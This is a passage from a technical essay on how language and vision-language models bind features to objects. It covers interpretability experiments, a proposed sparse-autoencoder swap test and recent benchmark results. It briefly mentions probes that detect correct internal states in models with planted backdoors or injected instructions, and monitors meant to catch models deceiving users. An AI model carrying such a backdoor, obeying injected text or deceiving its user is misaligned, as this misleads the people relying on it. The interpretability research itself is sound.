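The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. Each of the other two terms adds a fixed amount to only one group. The experimenters fitted the weights and the width to results from the small Gemma model on one task, with 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. As the positional results suggest, the fitted curve was narrow at the start of the list, wider in the middle and narrower again at the end.

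On combinations held out of the fitting, the formula's predictions agreed with the model's behaviour at 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the reported 95% agreement. This score measures how similar two probability distributions are, averaged over many texts, not the share of individual answers that the formula gets right. Predicting that every group is equally likely scores about 0.5, and a version in which the model always chooses the group at $i_P$ scores 0.44. Replacing the bell curve with a single sharp peak but keeping the other two signals gives 0.85.

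Removing any one term from the formula lowers agreement, which shows that each signal matters. Without the positional term, agreement falls to about 0.67. Without the lexical term, it falls to 0.75 when the answer is last in its group but only to 0.94 when it is first. Without the reflexive term, the pattern reverses, with agreement at 0.92 when the answer is last and 0.69 when it is first. The formula is a simplification because it only adds the signals together. In the model, a lexical signal grew stronger when it pointed near the positional signal's target and weaker when it pointed near the reflexive signal's target.

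Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the groups, up to 500 tokens at a time, to resemble more realistic texts. The pattern held with little filler, but as the filler increased, the lexical signal weakened and the positional one became more blurred. At about 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They suggest this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

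### Locations as tags in images

Vision-language models appear to use an object's location as its binding tag. Assouel and colleagues studied seven open models from the Qwen and LLaVA families, mostly by having them complete a description. For example, an image shows an orange triangle and a purple triangle, the prompt mentions the orange one, and the model has to supply the purple one.

They traced the process to particular attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A head computes a query vector for the token it is updating and a key vector for each token it can draw on, and it takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys best match the query. In the example, one group of heads acts at the words "orange triangle" and retrieves that object's location from the image. A second group acts at the end of the prompt and selects the location of the object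 not mentioned in the prompt. A third uses that location to retrieve "purple" and "triangle" from the image patches there. In Qwen2-VL, these groups lie mainly in layers 12 to 16, 18 to 19 and 20 to 27.

The locations seem to reflect where objects are relative to each other, not just their image coordinates. In one experiment, four objects formed a square that the experimenters moved around a larger grid, so that the object at the grid's centre was sometimes the square's top left corner and sometimes another corner. In the Qwen models, the central object's internal location depended mostly on which corner it was, even though its position in the image never changed. The result was less clear in the LLaVA models.

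To test whether the models use these locations, Assouel and colleagues estimated the vector for each one by averaging, much as Feng and Steinhardt had done for text. They then subtracted one location's vector and added another's while the models described realistic scenes of two coloured animals. This redirected the description to the other animal more than 79% of the time, for every model and every group of heads. They tried a range of strengths for the change and numbers of heads and reported the best result, so this is a favourable estimate.

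Assouel and colleagues reported a cleaner test in an earlier version of the study, which covered only Qwen2-VL. The model saw an image of four objects, each with a different colour and shape, and had to name the colour of one shape. The researchers swapped the location information in the keys of two objects' patches and changed nothing else. The model then gave the colour of the wrong object in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on which two objects were swapped. The swap had this effect in the layers with the heads that retrieve features, but worked much less well in earlier layers or in all layers at once. A single set of features for the whole scene could not explain the result, because the swap did not change which colours and shapes were in the image.

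The models appear to use the same locations for several tasks. Location vectors taken from the description task improved five models' answers about which object was above, below or beside another. In a counting task, Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy fell to zero when the experimenters switched off the 250 of its 2,560 heads that were most involved in the process. Switching off the 500 least involved left accuracy near 70%. The counting result is weaker evidence because the prompt told the model to list every object first, and the model would need the heads that fetch colours and shapes to make any such list.

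### Do failed locations cause the errors?

Assouel and colleagues claim that binding errors result directly from failures in this system. As evidence, they compare images in which every object has a different colour and shape with images in which objects share features, such as nine objects that are all the combinations of three colours and three shapes. When objects share features, the models describe the missing object less accurately, and their internal vectors represent the objects' locations less clearly.

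The drop in accuracy would not establish this by itself, because the completion task has a shortcut. If nine objects all differ in colour and shape, the missing one has the only colour and the only shape that appear in the image but not in the prompt. A model with a whole-scene set could identify it by comparing that set with the prompt. When the objects share three colours and three shapes, the eight descriptions in the prompt already mention every feature, so this comparison no longer helps. A model without any bindings might therefore show the same drop.

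Assouel and colleagues provide better evidence with an intervention. They averaged the output of the location-selecting heads for each location across successful trials with distinct features, then inserted these averages into trials with shared features.

| Model | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, after the intervention | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
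| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

The last column is calculated from the others. In the earlier version of the study, a similar change to Qwen2-VL raised accuracy from 89% to 94% with nine objects and from 59% to 70% with sixteen, closing about half of the gap in each case.

The inserted vector also gives the model the missing object's location, so it would help equally whether the model's own location was blurred or was precise but wrong, perhaps because of an earlier error in identifying a shape. The gains therefore show that some errors arise at or before the point where the model selects a location, and that it can often retrieve the right features once it has the right location, but they don't show that the locations themselves were at fault. In the four models in the table,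 between half and nearly nine tenths of the gap remained. Some of those errors may come from later steps, or the averaged vectors may have been poor substitutes. Assouel and colleagues acknowledged in the earlier version that they did not know why shared features degrade the locations.

Their claim that errors trace directly to these failures is therefore too strong, but a weaker version is well supported. The models use locations to bind features, and supplying a better location corrects some of the errors.

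### Correct pairings behind wrong answers

A model can also represent the right pairing internally and still give the wrong answer. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) presents a method for reading whole statements from a language model's activations. Given a text in which Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, the method should return those two facts and not that Greg is a physicist.

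The method first uses ordinary probes to read the names and occupations from individual tokens. This yields a feature list for each token (Greg, nurse, Laura and physicist) but doesn't show which name goes with which occupation. The method then compares the tokens' vectors in what Feng and colleagues call a binding subspace, a set of directions in which the vectors for items that belong together are similar. In this subspace, the vector for "Greg" is close to the one for "nurse" and far from the one for "physicist". The method pairs each name with the occupation whose vector is closest.

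Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple English sentences built from templates, but the probes also worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish. They tested the method in a closed world, where the possible properties and their values form a fixed list (earlier version of the paper, 2024). Reading arbitrary statements from ordinary text would be much harder.

They then applied the probes in three situations where models' answers did not match the text. In the first, an instruction injected into the prompt misled the model. In the second, the model had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted during training. In the third, gender bias was involved, and a model's answer may follow a stereotype about an occupation instead of the text. In all three, the statements the probes recovered still matched the text. Feng and colleagues conclude that language models often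 represent the situation correctly but report it incorrectly.

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) offers some independent support. It compares three ways of identifying the gender of a person whose occupation is given in a text. Asking the model directly works well when the text fits the stereotype, but accuracy drops substantially when it does not. Reading the answer from the binding subspace is more robust when the text does not fit the stereotype, and the paper's own method of reading bindings from activations does well in both cases.

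Gender bias is the most relevant case for the reply. Suppose a text describes a male nurse and a female chief executive, and the model says that the nurse is female. This is misbinding, because the model has combined real features of the text wrongly, but the correct pairing was available in its activations. The injected instructions and backdoors are less relevant, because someone designed them to produce false answers. None of the three situations resembles a crowded image, in which the model may never have formed the correct pairing. The probes therefore show that some wrong pairings come from a failure to report the correct one, but not how many.

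### Noisy binding and missing binding

Many wrong answers together would show whether a model binds items imprecisely or not at all, though a single one may not. Suppose a text lists 20 people and their drinks, and a model names the wrong drink for the tenth person. If it had only the names and drinks, without how they were paired, each of the 19 other drinks would be equally likely, and the ninth and eleventh would together account for about 11% of the errors. If it had looked for the tenth pair but located it imprecisely, those two drinks would account for much more.

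The formula of Gur-Arieh and colleagues implies the second pattern. In an ordinary text, the lexical and reflexive terms both give weight only to the correct group. Only the bell curve gives weight to the other groups, and it gives the most to the nearest. Their experiments with transferred vectors fit this prediction, since the answers that no single signal explained clustered around the one indicated by the positional signal and became rarer with distance. A direct test would count the errors models make on unaltered texts. It would also have to vary the order of the drinks, in case a model tends to choose those near the end.

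A network that represents groupings could therefore still misbind if its tags are too similar or its record of position is blurred. The interventions favour this explanation for the models researchers have tested, because changing a tag redirected the model's answer, which could not happen if the model did not use tags.

A feature list without tags can omit useful information even on trials where the tags fail. A blurred positional signal might still narrow 20 candidates down to three, but without it all 20 would appear equally likely. The problem is even clearer when a model uses the wrong location, because that location explains which wrong answer it gives. Leaving out position loses nothing in extreme cases, such as when thousands of tokens of filler have erased the positional signal for an item.

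### Tags are features too

The defender can give a better answer by including the tags in the list. Like the vectors for "red" and "France", a binding tag is a vector that the network adds to other vectors. If features are directions in activation space, there is no reason to exclude the directions that mark items as belonging together. A reader could then work out who lives where from the list for the text about Alice and Bob. The lexical signal doesn't even need tags, because the list for the token "tea" already gives the pairing if it includes "Tim".

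Adding groupings to the list is a good answer to the claim that no list of features could ever convey binding. However, it abandons the argument from binding errors, which held that a list can leave out groupings because networks barely represent them. This defence grants that networks do represent groupings, so it no longer relies on the errors.

A feature list would need to record more than the names of the active features to describe the tags that mark which items belong together. Feng and Steinhardt found that mixtures of tags, and even tags extended beyond the original ones, still worked if they were far enough apart. A tag is therefore more like a point in a continuous space than a switch, and the list would have to record where that point lies. In the middle of a long text, an entry such as "tenth pair" would suggest more precision than the model has. The list would also have to cover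 the token after each name, since Feng and Steinhardt found that this token carries the name's binding information as well. Whether a sparse dictionary would contain entries for tags at all is a separate question.

Even a complete list of the tags does not show which ones the model matches with each other. The vectors $b_E(0)$ and $b_A(0)$, which mark the first person and the first country, need not be the same, so labelling both "tag 0" relies on already knowing that the model matches them. An analyst with four unlabelled tag vectors, two on people and two on countries, could not tell from the list which person's tag went with which country's.

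What the list lacks is the matching operation, the step in which the network compares tags on different tokens. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that certain attention heads perform it. An attention head scores how well token $j$ matches token $i$ as $x_i^\top M x_j$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the tokens' vectors and the matrix $M$ combines the head's learned rules for computing queries and keys. If each vector is the sum of a content $f$ and a tag $b$, the score has four parts:

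$$x_i^\top M x_j = f_i^\top M f_j + f_i^\top M b_j + b_i^\top M f_j + b_i^\top M b_j$$

The last part compares the two tags. In a head that matches people with countries by their tags, it would be large when the tags belong to the same pair and small otherwise. A second network could have the same vectors but a different $M$, which gives a high score to the first person's tag with the second country's. Both networks would have identical tagged lists for the text about Alice and Bob, but one would place Bob in Bangkok and the other in Paris.

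The interventions show that the effect of an entry in the list depends on the other tokens and on how the model searches them. Exchanging the tags on both the people and the countries changed all four entries but left the answers as they were, because each person's tag still matched the same country's. In the experiment with "cod", an analyst who found the pointer in the final token's vector might label it "cod" and expect that answer, but the model had nothing to retrieve when the text didn't contain the word.

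Adding the matching operation need not make the description much longer. A model's learned weights are the same for every text, so an analyst could work out $M$ once for each head and then apply it to any tagged list. The probes of Feng and colleagues do something similar. They read features from each token and then use one fixed subspace to pair them. But one rule is unlikely to be enough. Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed three kinds of lookup, whose weights depended on the items' positions, to predict how a small model would answer questions about a list of 20 groups.

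## How to test whether a sparse feature description leaves binding out

Anyone with a model and a sparse autoencoder can test whether the dictionary's entries preserve the pairings that the model uses. The test has four steps: write texts that differ only in their pairings, compare the active entries, run the model on the autoencoder's reconstruction, and edit an entry that seems to act as a binding tag. The version below is for a language model, but it also works for images if the researcher swaps the colours of two objects.

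### Write swapped texts

Four sentences make a convenient set:

- A1: The square is red and the circle is blue.
- A2: The circle is blue and the square is red.
- B1: The square is blue and the circle is red.
- B2: The circle is red and the square is blue.

All four sentences contain the same words, but the square is red in both A sentences and blue in both B sentences. The researcher asks "What colour is the square?" and checks that the model answers "red" for the A sentences and "blue" for the B sentences. The question should come after the sentence so that it cannot affect the vectors for the words before it.

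If the model gives the same answer to the A and B sentences, it isn't using the pairing, so omitting the pairing isn't a flaw in the list. If the answers differ, the researcher should write many such sets, with both rare and common combinations, because a dictionary may represent them differently.

### Compare the active entries

For the pooled comparison, the researcher adds up each entry's strength over all the tokens in a sentence. If $F_i$ is the total for entry $i$, the useful quantity is

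$$c_i = F_i(A1) + F_i(A2) - F_i(B1) - F_i(B2)$$

$c_i$ is zero for an entry that responds only to which words occur, and for one that responds to "red" coming before "blue", which happens in A1 and B2. An entry for "red square" would be active in both A sentences and neither B sentence, so its $c_i$ would be positive.

Counting the entries that differ between A1 and B1 would not be enough, because active entries change with context for many reasons, and a researcher might mistake those changes for binding. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the entries active on a noun such as "shovel" with those active on the same noun in "yellow shovel". They built 200 such sequences, with up to five adjectives each. Typically 20% to 60% of the noun's original entries disappeared, even though the noun still referred to the same kind of object. In their synthetic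 data, by contrast, when two features were combined, a wide enough autoencoder activated nearly the union of the entries for each.

Next, the researcher compares the sentences token by token. If the model copies the shape to the colour word, an entry for "square" will be active on "red" in the A sentences but not in the B sentences. Matching tags are harder to find, because a tag for the first clause would be active on "red" in both A1 and B2, so its $c_i$ on that token would be zero. The researcher has to compare two tokens, since "red" and "square" carry matching tags in both A sentences and different ones in both B sentences. The researcher can look for such matches with a probe that takes the entries of both tokens, and should test it on new words.

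The comparison should also include later tokens. *Slot Machines* (2026) gives a model lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and asks which name goes with a trait. The experimenters swap vectors between lists, either for the current character or for the previous one, to find out where the model stores this information.

### Run the model on the reconstruction

The researcher also needs to test whether the model could answer from what the dictionary keeps, because comparing entries does not show this. They replace the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, $\hat{x}$, and let the model continue. They then ask two questions to measure different losses. "Is there anything red?" requires only the feature, while "What colour is the square?" requires the pairing. Half of the texts for the first question should contain nothing red, so that guessing scores 50% on both.

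Researchers commonly test autoencoders by replacing activations in this way, but they usually measure the effect on ordinary text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) report that their largest dictionary for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, recovered 98% of the predictive performance that the model lost when they set the activations to zero. This average could hide a serious loss of binding, since few words in ordinary text depend on which of two objects has a property. No published study appears to have compared the two questions after reconstruction.

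A reconstruction is always imperfect, and the colour question may be more sensitive to any damage to the activations. To check this, the researcher should add a random vector with the same length as the reconstruction error to the original activations. If this harms performance on the colour question much less than the reconstruction does, general damage is unlikely to explain the result.

The result also depends on which layer is tested. At a very early layer, the reconstruction could preserve the words and their order, and later layers could work out the pairing again. At a very late layer, the model may already have retrieved the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the positional and lexical signals on the items' own tokens mattered mainly in layers 12 to 19, and the reflexive signal in layers 6 to 12. When they stopped the final token in layers 11 to 16 from attending to the item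 in the question, accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. The layer numbers will differ in other models, so the researcher should first find the layers where exchanging the original vectors changes the answer.

### Edit a suspected tag

The last step tests whether an entry helps the model bind items or only varies with the pairing. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a suitable design for whole vectors. The experimenters swap averaged vectors, as Feng and Steinhardt do, but edit only the token for the entity in the question. They compute the averages on half of the entities and test on the rest, so the edit cannot depend on particular words.

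The same idea works for a single entry $t$. If its strengths on the two colour words are $f_t(\text{red})$ and $f_t(\text{blue})$, and its direction is $d_t$, exchanging them gives

$$x'_{\text{red}} = x_{\text{red}} + [f_t(\text{blue}) - f_t(\text{red})]\,d_t$$

$$x'_{\text{blue}} = x_{\text{blue}} + [f_t(\text{red}) - f_t(\text{blue})]\,d_t$$

The edit leaves the rest of both vectors unchanged, including the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) takes the same precaution when it removes or keeps chosen entries. If $t$ is a tag, the model should now call the red square blue but still report that something is red. Swapping the shapes' tags as well should restore the original answer, as it did for Feng and Steinhardt's people and countries. Adding the effects of the two separate edits would give the wrong prediction,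 because each edit alone reverses the answer but both together leave it unchanged.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports candidate entries in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Some tracked how far a token was from the start of its sentence. Others came in pairs with nearly opposite directions and switched on and off as the topic changed. One pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

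For several of these pairs, strengthening one entry moved the model's continuation towards that entry's topic in the current text. A language model judged which topic each continuation matched. For the highest-scoring pairs, it rated 2% to 5% of continuations unclear when given examples from the same text, but 53% to 80% when given examples from other texts. The entries' meanings therefore seem to depend on the text, as a tag's would. However, an entry could track the current topic without pairing anything, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not directly shown a binding mechanism.

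### A case with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher runs the test on 500 sets of four sentences, with extra texts for the question about red. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Activations at the chosen layer | "Is there anything red?" | "What colour is the square?" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 96% |
| Original plus a random vector as long as the error | 95% | 91% |
| Reconstruction | 94% | 60% |

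After correction for guessing, the reconstruction lowers the first score from 96% to 88% and the second from 92% to 20%. The random vector lowers the second score only to 82%. Suppose also that no entry's $c_i$ differs reliably from zero, and that a probe on the entries cannot recover the pairing. Exchanging whole tag vectors reverses 90% of the answers, but exchanging the best candidate entry reverses only 3%, about as many as exchanging a random entry.

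These results would mean that the model uses the pairing but the dictionary leaves most of it in the reconstruction error. The researcher could check this by adding the error back only at the colour and shape words. If accuracy on the colour question recovered, the reconstruction error at those words would contain the missing information.

Other results would have different explanations:

| Result | Likely meaning |
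|---|---|
| The model gives the same answer to A and B sentences | It does not use the pairing here, so the list omits nothing it uses |
| Pooled entries differ and the colour question survives | The dictionary has conjunctive entries, at least for these combinations |
| Only the token-by-token entries differ and the colour question survives | Location or tags carry the pairing, and a pooled list would lose it |
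| No difference appears in the entries, but the colour question survives | Many entries share the pairing, or later layers reconstruct it from word order |
| Both questions fail after reconstruction | The dictionary is too inaccurate for a test of binding |

If editing an entry swaps the answer to one question and leaves the answer to the other unchanged, the entry is probably part of the binding mechanism. A failed edit is less informative because the tag might be spread over several entries, or the model might have a copy on another token.

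### How a dictionary can mislead

A dictionary may contain conjunctive entries even if the network has a compositional code. Suppose a token's vector is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, "red" and "square". Separate entries for "red" and "square" need a total strength of 2 to rebuild the sum. A single entry that points midway between them needs a strength of only $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The training penalty on strengths therefore favours the combined entry if the dictionary has room.

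Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one might have nine entries, one for each pair of colour and shape, and need only one. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tested this idea on networks with two hidden dimensions and data made from sets of combined features. It is weak evidence because an experimenter later agreed with a critic that the true features of one dataset were not the intended ones.

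Conjunctive entries make binding look better covered than it is. If red squares are common in the training data and purple hexagons are rare, the dictionary might learn "red square" but describe a purple hexagon with separate entries for color and shape. A test that used only common combinations would miss this gap. A conjunctive entry may also suggest a pairing that the network does not represent. If the network produces the same vector for two images of a square and a circle with their colors swapped, the autoencoder must give both images the same entries, even if one entry is labeled "red square". Finding this error requires comparing the two images.

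A second difficulty is that features split and merge as the dictionary's size changes. Leask and colleagues inserted entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the effect on reconstruction. Some entries improved reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed information. Others duplicated information it already captured, so they had to replace similar entries. Of the 1,536 entries in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size. The rest included entries that had split from a broader one and entries that seemed to combine several.

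To study the combined entries, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 dictionary entries. It described each with about four simpler components and explained 55% of the variance in the directions. An entry for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Simplifying the list for a whole scene this way would be risky, because breaking "red square" and "blue circle" into their parts would discard the pairings. Splitting can cause the opposite error. If "red" has separate entries for early and late positions in a sentence, A1 and B1 will have different lists even if neither list contains the pairing. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes, which makes sense for the swap test too.

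Binding can also disappear into the reconstruction error because it accounts for little of the activation vector. Suppose a tag has strength $s$ along a direction at right angles to everything else, and the dictionary has an entry of length one for that direction. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of strength, the best strength $f$ for the entry minimises

$$(s-f)^2 + \lambda f$$

The training objective is lowest at $f = s - \lambda/2$ if $s$ is greater than $\lambda/2$, and at $f = 0$ otherwise. It depends on a component's size, not its importance to the model, so a weak tag gets no active entry however much the answer depends on it. Uselis and colleagues found that nearly all the information about pairings in CLIP was in a small part of the variance, so this is a realistic concern.

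### What binding schemes would do to dictionaries and steering

Wattenberg and Viégas work out how different binding schemes would affect the dictionary and attempts to steer a model by changing its features. In a network with slots, each of $m$ features would have a separate version in every slot, so a good autoencoder would find about $2m$ dictionary entries for two slots and $3m$ for three. An analyst could match the versions by finding one matrix that maps many entries to their counterparts.

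Echoes would also make steering unreliable. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds information about the previous token to the current one:

$$t'_i = t_i + At_{i-1}$$

Here $A$ is a fixed matrix. If $v$ is the direction for toxic content, $v$ represents toxicity in the current token and $Av$ represents it in the previous one. A probe trained on harmless final words might detect toxicity using only $Av$. Subtracting $Av$ would leave $v$ on other tokens, and $v$ may have more influence on the next word. Effective steering might require subtracting $c_1v + c_2Av$, with different values for $c_1$ and $c_2$. The best direction for predicting behaviour would then differ from the best direction for changing it. For the same reason, editing one transformed copy of a suspected tag might fail even if the network uses the tag.

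A network could instead bind features by multiplying their vectors and compressing the result. Every ordered pair of features would then have its own direction, so a thousand features could produce a million dictionary entries. Most would be too rare for the autoencoder to learn. Steering "red" would also be difficult, because red would have a different direction in each combination. Wattenberg and Viégas see a possible sign of such multiplication in an earlier dictionary that had separate entries for prepositions in scientific writing and in discussions of poetry.

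If the network chose new tags for each text, an autoencoder could not learn them, and steering the content features would not change them. Feng and Steinhardt's experiments make this less likely for short lists, since their averaged tags worked across many texts. But autoencoders usually learn from general text, where such lists may be too rare for the autoencoder to learn an entry for their tags.

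Some researchers are modifying the tools to handle relations. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) argues that earlier decompositions ignore binding among components, and proposes probes that look for it directly. *PolySAE* (2026) lets the decoder use interactions between features as well as individual features. In one example, it combines features for "proved", "star" and "reputation", which the paper calls relational binding. But the decoder still receives only the strengths of the features, so if these are identical for two scenes that differ only in which properties belong to which objects, multiplying them cannot distinguish the scenes.

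### The nearest published test

The closest published test uses a spatial relation instead of colours and shapes. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, made 355 pairs of construction scenes, with the same worker near an excavator in one scene and far from it in the other. Zhou trained sparse autoencoders at five places in the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and looked for the single entry that best identified each property. An entry's score is the chance that it ranks a random scene with the property above a random scene without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

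| Property | Best single entry | Linear probe at the same place |
|---|---|---|
| Worker present | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Excavator present | 0.826 | 0.999 |
| Worker near excavator | 0.548 | 0.824 |

The best dictionary entry kept about 71% of the probe's advantage over 0.5 for the worker and 65% for the excavator, but only 15% for their relation. This is what one would expect from a dictionary that records objects but not how they are arranged. Zhou concludes that the relation is distributed across many directions.

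The comparison cannot show whether the dictionary loses the relation, because the probe uses the whole vector while each entry is only one part of it. A probe on all the entries might recover the relation, or the relation might be in the 16% to 20% of the variance that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct. The features were also not perfectly matched. When asked directly, the model reported a worker in 69% of the near scenes and 55% of the far ones, which suggests that moving the worker also changed how visible he was.

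Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to study how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". A list of the names and how often each appears is enough to find the answer, because "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so success on this task would not show that a dictionary preserves binding.

### Which uses need binding

A feature list is enough for uses that depend only on whether something is present. It can help find texts about explosives, identify a document's language or check whether an image contains a worker. For these purposes, a dictionary that fails the colour question but passes "Is there anything red?" may be adequate.

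Binding matters when the answer depends on who did what to whom. "Alice deceived Bob" and "Bob deceived Alice" could both produce the list "Alice, Bob, deception". That list would be enough for a monitor that flags any mention of deception, but not for one that has to tell whether a model is deceiving its user or describing how someone else deceived the user.

Zhou's construction scenes show how a model can respond to which objects are present instead of how they are related. Qwen2.5-VL-7B called 76% of the scenes hazardous when they included a worker far from the excavator, but only 11% of the same scenes with the worker removed. If a benchmark's safe images mostly lacked a worker or an excavator, the model could score well without using the distance between them. A deception monitor could pass in the same way if its test compared deceptive texts only with texts that did not mention deception.

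## Whether the argument holds for stronger models

The reply from binding errors relies on models misbinding often, so it loses its evidence if errors become rarer as models improve, even if it was right about the models that made them. It also treats a model's state as a single list, which is harder to defend when a model reasons in writing or looks at an image several times before answering. The premise that a description need contain only what the network represents does not depend on how good the model is.

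How far errors have declined depends on the task and on how much a model reasons before answering. Campbell and colleagues tested models from 2024, so their scores can't be used to judge how current models perform. The 2026 results cover models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, but newer models are already in use, so these results may also understate what the best models can do.

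### Searching for a combination

Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, ran the classic search experiments on six model configurations. In the test most relevant to binding, a model had to say in one word whether an image contained a red T among red Ls and black Ts. Each display size had 50 images, half of them with the target. When the distractors were all black, every configuration was perfect at every display size. The harder search separated them:

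| Model | Reasoning before the answer | Accuracy with 32 letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 98% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Optional, rarely used | 98% |

Sonnet 4.6 made five errors without reasoning and one with it, too small a difference to show that reasoning helped. Its score without reasoning is about 80% after correcting for guessing. Opus 4.8 could choose how much to reason and typically produced about five tokens per answer, so it achieved a near-perfect score without writing out its reasoning.

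A model could solve this search too by counting features alone, because reds outnumber Ls by one only when the target is present. But with 32 letters, it would have to distinguish roughly 17 reds from 16 Ls, and counting that precisely in a single pass would be hard. The high scores are therefore better evidence of binding than high scores with four letters would be, though a test with swapped pairs would be more convincing.

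Wick also used the number of reasoning tokens as a rough equivalent of human search time. For GPT-5.5, each extra letter added about five tokens when the target was present and three when it was absent. People take more time per letter when the target is absent, as an item-by-item search predicts. Three tokens are hardly enough to describe a letter, so GPT-5.5 probably did not go through the display item by item in writing. When Wick made every letter black and asked for a T among Ls, GPT-5.5 came closer to the human pattern, adding 12.5 tokens per letter when the target was absent and 3.8 when it was present. Opus 4.8 answered each of those trials correctly with three or four tokens. However, a model with a feature for the letter T could do this task without binding a colour to a shape.

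Some of the remaining errors are not binding errors. When Opus 4.8 was shown only vertical bars and asked whether any was tilted, it answered yes on 49 of 100 trials, reporting a feature that was not in the image.

### Counting, with and without visible steps

In *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026), nine models counted black dots on a white background. A model's counting range is the largest number of dots up to which its answers are exactly right at least 80% of the time. The other columns give accuracy on a shared set of images with up to 60 dots. For the last column, the model could place numbered tags on the image and look at the result before answering.

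| Model | Counting range, answer only | Answer only | Written reasoning | Numbered tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 72% | 80% | 62% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 48% | 40% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 36% | 58% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 48% | 28% | 36% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 52% | 22% | 38% |
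| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 54% | 66% | 28% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 66% | 66% | 50% |

The ranges are rough, and the limit for Gemini 3.1 Pro could be anywhere from 50 to 200 objects. Even so, a single limit of about five no longer applies to all models.

Some models reason without showing it, so an "answer only" response may take more than a single pass. Gemini 3.7 Flash used a median of 480 hidden tokens per answer, and more than 3,000 with 150 dots. The two Qwen models used none, so their ranges of six and seven are the clearest single-pass figures. When Jia and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning, GPT-5 mini's range fell from seven to two and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from seven to four. They could not switch it off in Gemini 3.7 Flash, so its single-pass range is unknown.

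Because the dots are identical, this task tests only whether a model can keep objects apart. It is still useful for judging whether visible steps describe what a model does. Writing out steps does not guarantee that a model takes the objects one at a time. With 80 or more dots, Gemini 3.7 Flash counted row by row in its written reasoning in six cases, and was right every time. In the other 24, it estimated the number in each region and added the estimates, and was right only eight times.

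The tags gave mixed evidence too. When Jia and colleagues secretly removed a correct tag that Gemini 3.7 Flash had placed, the model restored it in 84% of runs, so it was evidently checking the tags against the image. But when they allowed only one tag per look, the same model left 68% of the objects untagged and still answered well, so its visible steps could not have included the whole count on those trials.

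Counting objects in photographs remains harder. With two to ten objects, the models' answer-only accuracy ranged from 59% to 92%. With 8 to 80 objects, it ranged from 11% to 52%, and even the strongest model fell to about 20% with more than 60 objects. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a similar decline in models that reasoned in writing, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. These models missed a larger share of the objects as the true count rose. The best agent with code tools, Claude Fable 5, scored 50.6% across that paper's visual tasks, far below the human participants.

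### Attributes in crowded photographs

*What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?* (Mundra, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of attribute binding. Each multiple-choice question describes one object in a crowded scene, such as the blue-handled bottle on the top shelf of the rightmost rack, and asks about one of its attributes. By an automatic count, the average target shares its scene with about 48 other objects of the same kind.

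People answered 89.3% of the questions about real photographs correctly, while the best model, GPT-5 with medium reasoning, answered 52.8% correctly. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 scored 32.0%, slightly below the 34.3% that someone would get by always choosing the most common answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5% with low reasoning. A defender of the reply can therefore point to continued failures, at least in models up to early 2026.

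However, many of these failures may come from finding the wrong object. When Mundra and colleagues marked the target in the image instead of describing it, accuracy rose by about 15.5 points on average. Cropping the image around the target raised the average for 13 open models from 39.5% to between 48% and 49%. Models failed on 26% of questions about a pillow's type but 78% of those about its colour. This difference would arise if models read the attribute from a neighbouring pillow, because neighbours are more likely to share a type than a colour. It would also arise if models didn't pair attributes with objects at all, and the two explanations have opposite consequences for the reply.

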